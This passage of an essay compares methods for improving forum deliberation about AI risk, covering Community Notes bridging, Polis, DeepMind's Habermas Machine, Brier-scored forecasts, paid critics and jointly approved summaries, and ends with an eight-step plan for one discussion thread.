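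Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. When both rules published a note, the new rule typically did so less than an hour sooner. The new rule makes it harder for one account to block a note but easier for a few accounts to promote a bad one. In a simulated attack, five established accounts succeeded in promoting 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under X's rule.

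AI has increased the supply of Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer, run by their own team at X's parent company, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. People still do all the rating, so their attention is now the scarce resource. The AI writer saves some of it by deleting its own notes when early ratings look bad.

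Raters also seem to avoid hard work. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked 382 people how hard it would be to check the claims in about 2,250 posts on vaccines. The harder a claim was to check, the less likely the post was to get a successful note. This is a problem for a forum about AI, where a specialist may need an afternoon to confirm a mistake in a safety report. A note that gives a page number has a better chance, because a rater can check it in a minute.

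*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Once a note is visible, many more people rate it. Those who share its author's views tend to support it, while opponents vote against it, which can end the agreement that got the note published.

### Can agreement between camps bury the truth?

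The most serious objection to bridging is that a true claim can fail because one camp dislikes it. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that during the 2024 US presidential election, X showed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of notes overall. X showed 39% of notes reporting scams and impersonation, which people in either camp have little reason to vote down.

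The same thing would happen to arguments about AI risk. The claim "This company's safety training won't work on its next model" may be true, but people who are relaxed about AI will probably rate it badly, and the rating model will attribute their low ratings to a difference in viewpoint, just as it would for a false claim that annoyed the same people. A claim that offends both camps does even worse. If an expert says a popular test of dangerous abilities measures nothing useful, neither camp will welcome the criticism, because the worried camp cites the test as proof of danger and the relaxed camp cites it as proof of safety. *Bridging Systems* (2023) raises a similar problem in politics, where people on the left and right may share a prejudice against the same minority.

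A forum can reduce the damage by using bridging only for corrections that readers can check, and never to rank arguments. For example, it could use bridging for the correction "The test on page 94 had the filters on", which should appeal to anyone who opens the report, and leave the conclusion "So the company is reckless" to the comments.

A method that guarantees space to each sizeable group may work better for the comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a short list of opinions. Bridging represented people better than ranking by engagement did, but usually worse than methods designed to give groups proportional representation. If a forum had ten places at the top of a thread, such a method could reserve one for a view that a tenth of the voters shared. That would protect a minority of sceptics on LessWrong,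 but not a lone biologist, who would still depend on someone checking page 94.

In practice, the software finds whichever division best explains the votes, and on a given forum this might be a quarrel about moderation instead of AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's model did pick out the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied, but X had over a million raters. LessWrong members have suggested a similar system for their site, but the administrators would have to run it because only they can see who voted for what.

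### Polis: a map of the disagreement

In Polis, a tool for public consultations, people vote on short statements written by other participants. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which ones they all support. Polis is useful for learning what a community thinks because a few prolific writers can't make their side look bigger than it is.

The simplest way to find common ground in votes like these is to rank each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement. Imagine a forum with 80 worried members and 20 sceptics:

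| Statement | Worried members who agree | Sceptics who agree | All members who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without new laws, AI will probably cause a catastrophe" | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| "Companies should publish the conditions of every safety test" | 75% | 70% | 74% |

An ordinary vote ranks the statement about catastrophe first. Max-min agreement scores it at 10% and the statement about publishing test conditions at 70%. The forum's members could then see that the sceptics agree with them on publishing test conditions, which they might never have learned from a thread about catastrophe.

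Polis captures people's reasons poorly. Two sceptics may cast the same vote against the statement about catastrophe, one because they think AI progress will stall and the other because they think companies will fix the problems in time. Someone also has to write statements that are short but not vague. A forum could use Polis to choose what to argue about, but it would have to hold the argument elsewhere.

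### The Habermas Machine

In the Habermas Machine, a language model writes the statement for the group. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding by talking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
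2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the winner or the top few.
5. The members rank what they see and criticise the winning statement. The system then writes new versions, and they vote again.

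The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other directly. The simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

The original experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They modestly preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people chose the AI's statement 56% of the time, and it did no better than the human one at including the minority's position. Disagreement fell in groups that used the system, but not in groups that held a discussion without a mediator.

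All these results are about whether people found common ground, not whether the views they shared were true. Tessler and colleagues say they deliberately did not consider whether the opinions had any substance. If five people had read only the blogger's summary of the safety report, the Habermas Machine could write a clear, fair statement that the model gives no real help with bioweapons, and all five might endorse it.

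The groups also had at most five members. In a group of thousands, the easiest statement for everybody to accept may be one that says very little. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, but nobody has shown that the method works at this scale.

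*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus. This matters on a forum about AI risk, where someone may do the most good by refusing to agree. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even if an AI can summarise a thousand opinions quickly, people still have to write theirs, read the result and come back when the discussion moves on.

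### Forecasts that someone scores later

None of these designs checks whether people were right. A forum could do this by asking members to attach probabilities to their claims and scoring them when the answer is known. The usual method is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. When the well-liked member said he'd be amazed if models gave dangerous help with bioweapons in the next five years, he might have meant a 5% chance. A model did 14 months later, so a 5% forecast would score 0.90. If the biologist had said 60%, she would score 0.16. Someone who says 50% about everything always gets 0.25.

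The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If you believe something has a 30% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.21. If you say 10% instead, it worsens to 0.25. A prize for the single best score would undermine this incentive, because people would then gain from making forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

One result is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, since things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Even 20 forecasts can mislead. Someone who guesses 20 coin tosses and claims to be 70% sure of each guess has about a 6% chance of being right at least 14 times, which would make the 70% look justified. Members could also get good scores by forecasting only easy things, so everyone should answer the same few questions.

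The extinction tournament showed that a good record on short-run questions is little help in deciding whom to trust about 2100. If members posted forecasts in ordinary threads, readers could at least see a well-liked member's record when he next made a confident claim, though it is uncertain whether they would care.

### Paying someone to find the mistakes

A forum that relies on volunteer critics will get few from the side with fewer members. It could instead pay two people to examine an important report, one who expects the report to understate the danger and one who expects it to overstate the danger. Both would receive the same fee whatever they found.

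It may help to choose critics who already have a view. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which Community Notes volunteers with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as other volunteers, with no notable drop in quality. A person who wants to find an error will read further than someone who doesn't care either way.

The closest thing to a trial on these forums is titotal's critique of AI 2027. Nobody commissioned it, but it led to a full reply and a corrected forecast. That is only one case, and the forecasters were unusually willing to engage. An AI company may ignore a forum completely. The forum can't force a reply, but it can put the critics' questions at the top of the thread and mark the ones the company hasn't answered.

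This could easily become unfair because asking a question takes much less effort than answering one, as Habryka's complaint about Achmiz shows. A limit of three questions per critic would help. The forum would also have to find the money and experts outside the small world that Ford describes. If the moderators choose both critics from among their friends, the exercise will look more independent than it is.

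### A summary that both sides accept

Newcomers to an old argument have to read hundreds of comments or trust whichever one is at the top. A standing summary would save them the trouble, as long as the people on each side thought it was fair.

Trials on Community Notes suggest that people can write this kind of text together. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals, and politically mixed pairs did especially well on posts that leaned Republican. They also describe Supernotes, in which a language model reads all the notes on a post, writes several new ones, and picks the one that a simulated jury of varied raters is most likely to find helpful. Raters preferred Supernotes to the best human-written notes. But notes are only a few sentences long and deal with one post, so a summary of the whole dispute over AI risk would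 be much harder to write.

If both sides must agree with every sentence of the summary, either can block anything awkward, and the summary will shrink to the few things nobody disputes. It would be better for each side to approve the description of its own position but not the other side's, and for both to approve a list of facts and a list of questions whose answers would change their minds. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk produced a list of such questions. If one side still refuses to sign, the summary can include that side's objection in its own words.

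A summary that nobody updates becomes misleading, and people may trust it longer than they would trust an old comment because it looks official. Each summary needs an editor and a date for its next revision.

### One thread, from posting to scoring

Suppose an AI company publishes a 180-page risk report on a new model, and a forum wants to discuss it as well as it can. It could combine the designs in this way:

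1. **Posting.** A member links to the report itself, under its original title. A notice at the top gives four short rules, including one that asks for a page number with any claim about what the report says. The experiment on r/science supports posting rules, but it didn't test this one.

2. **First forecasts.** Before they see any comments, readers can answer three questions. One might be whether the company's next model will give dangerous help with bioweapons while its filters are on. Nobody sees anyone else's answers yet. Experiments on group estimates give good reason to collect answers independently, although some groups did improve after seeing each other's.

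3. **The first day.** The site hides scores and shows the comments in random order, so that the biologist's has as good a chance as any other even though she arrives five hours late. A prompt reminds people to open the report, and a separate vote for agreement lets them promote comments they think are wrong. There is strong evidence that early votes can sway later ones. That random order leads to better conclusions about AI is conjecture, and it would certainly make people read more bad comments.

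4. **Corrections.** Anyone can propose a note of two or three sentences with a page number. If raters who usually disagree find it helpful, it appears under the title. The evidence from X supports this for factual claims, but a forum has far fewer raters. A moderator would therefore look up the page and publish the note if it is accurate, even if only a handful of people have rated it. This shortcut is conjecture, and it depends on the moderator being honest.

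5. **The first two weeks.** Two paid critics each publish a review and up to three questions for the company. The thread marks each question as answered or unanswered. Apart from cases like titotal's, this step is conjecture.

6. **Second forecasts.** At the end of the second week, readers answer the same three questions again. The site publishes the median and the spread from both rounds, and counts the people who answered twice separately, so that departures don't look like changes of mind. The tournament supports using the median. It gives little hope that the two camps will move closer together.

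7. **The summary.** A language model drafts a page on what the report found and what people still dispute. One member from each camp edits it and approves the account of their own side. The Habermas Machine and the trials on Community Notes offer some support, though on shorter texts and simpler subjects.

8. **Scoring.** On dates fixed at the start, someone who made no forecast looks up the answers. The scores go at the top of the old thread, and the forum links to them when the company publishes its next report. Fourteen months later, readers would see the well-liked member's 5% and the biologist's 60% before they read what either of them had to say. The arithmetic is sound, but it is conjecture that people would change whom they listen to.

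Hacker News couldn't do all of this without changing its rules, because its threads close after two weeks. On any forum, the full procedure would take so much work that it would be practical for only a few reports a year, too few to show which steps helped. The random order and the notes take little enough work that a forum could test them first on hundreds of ordinary threads.
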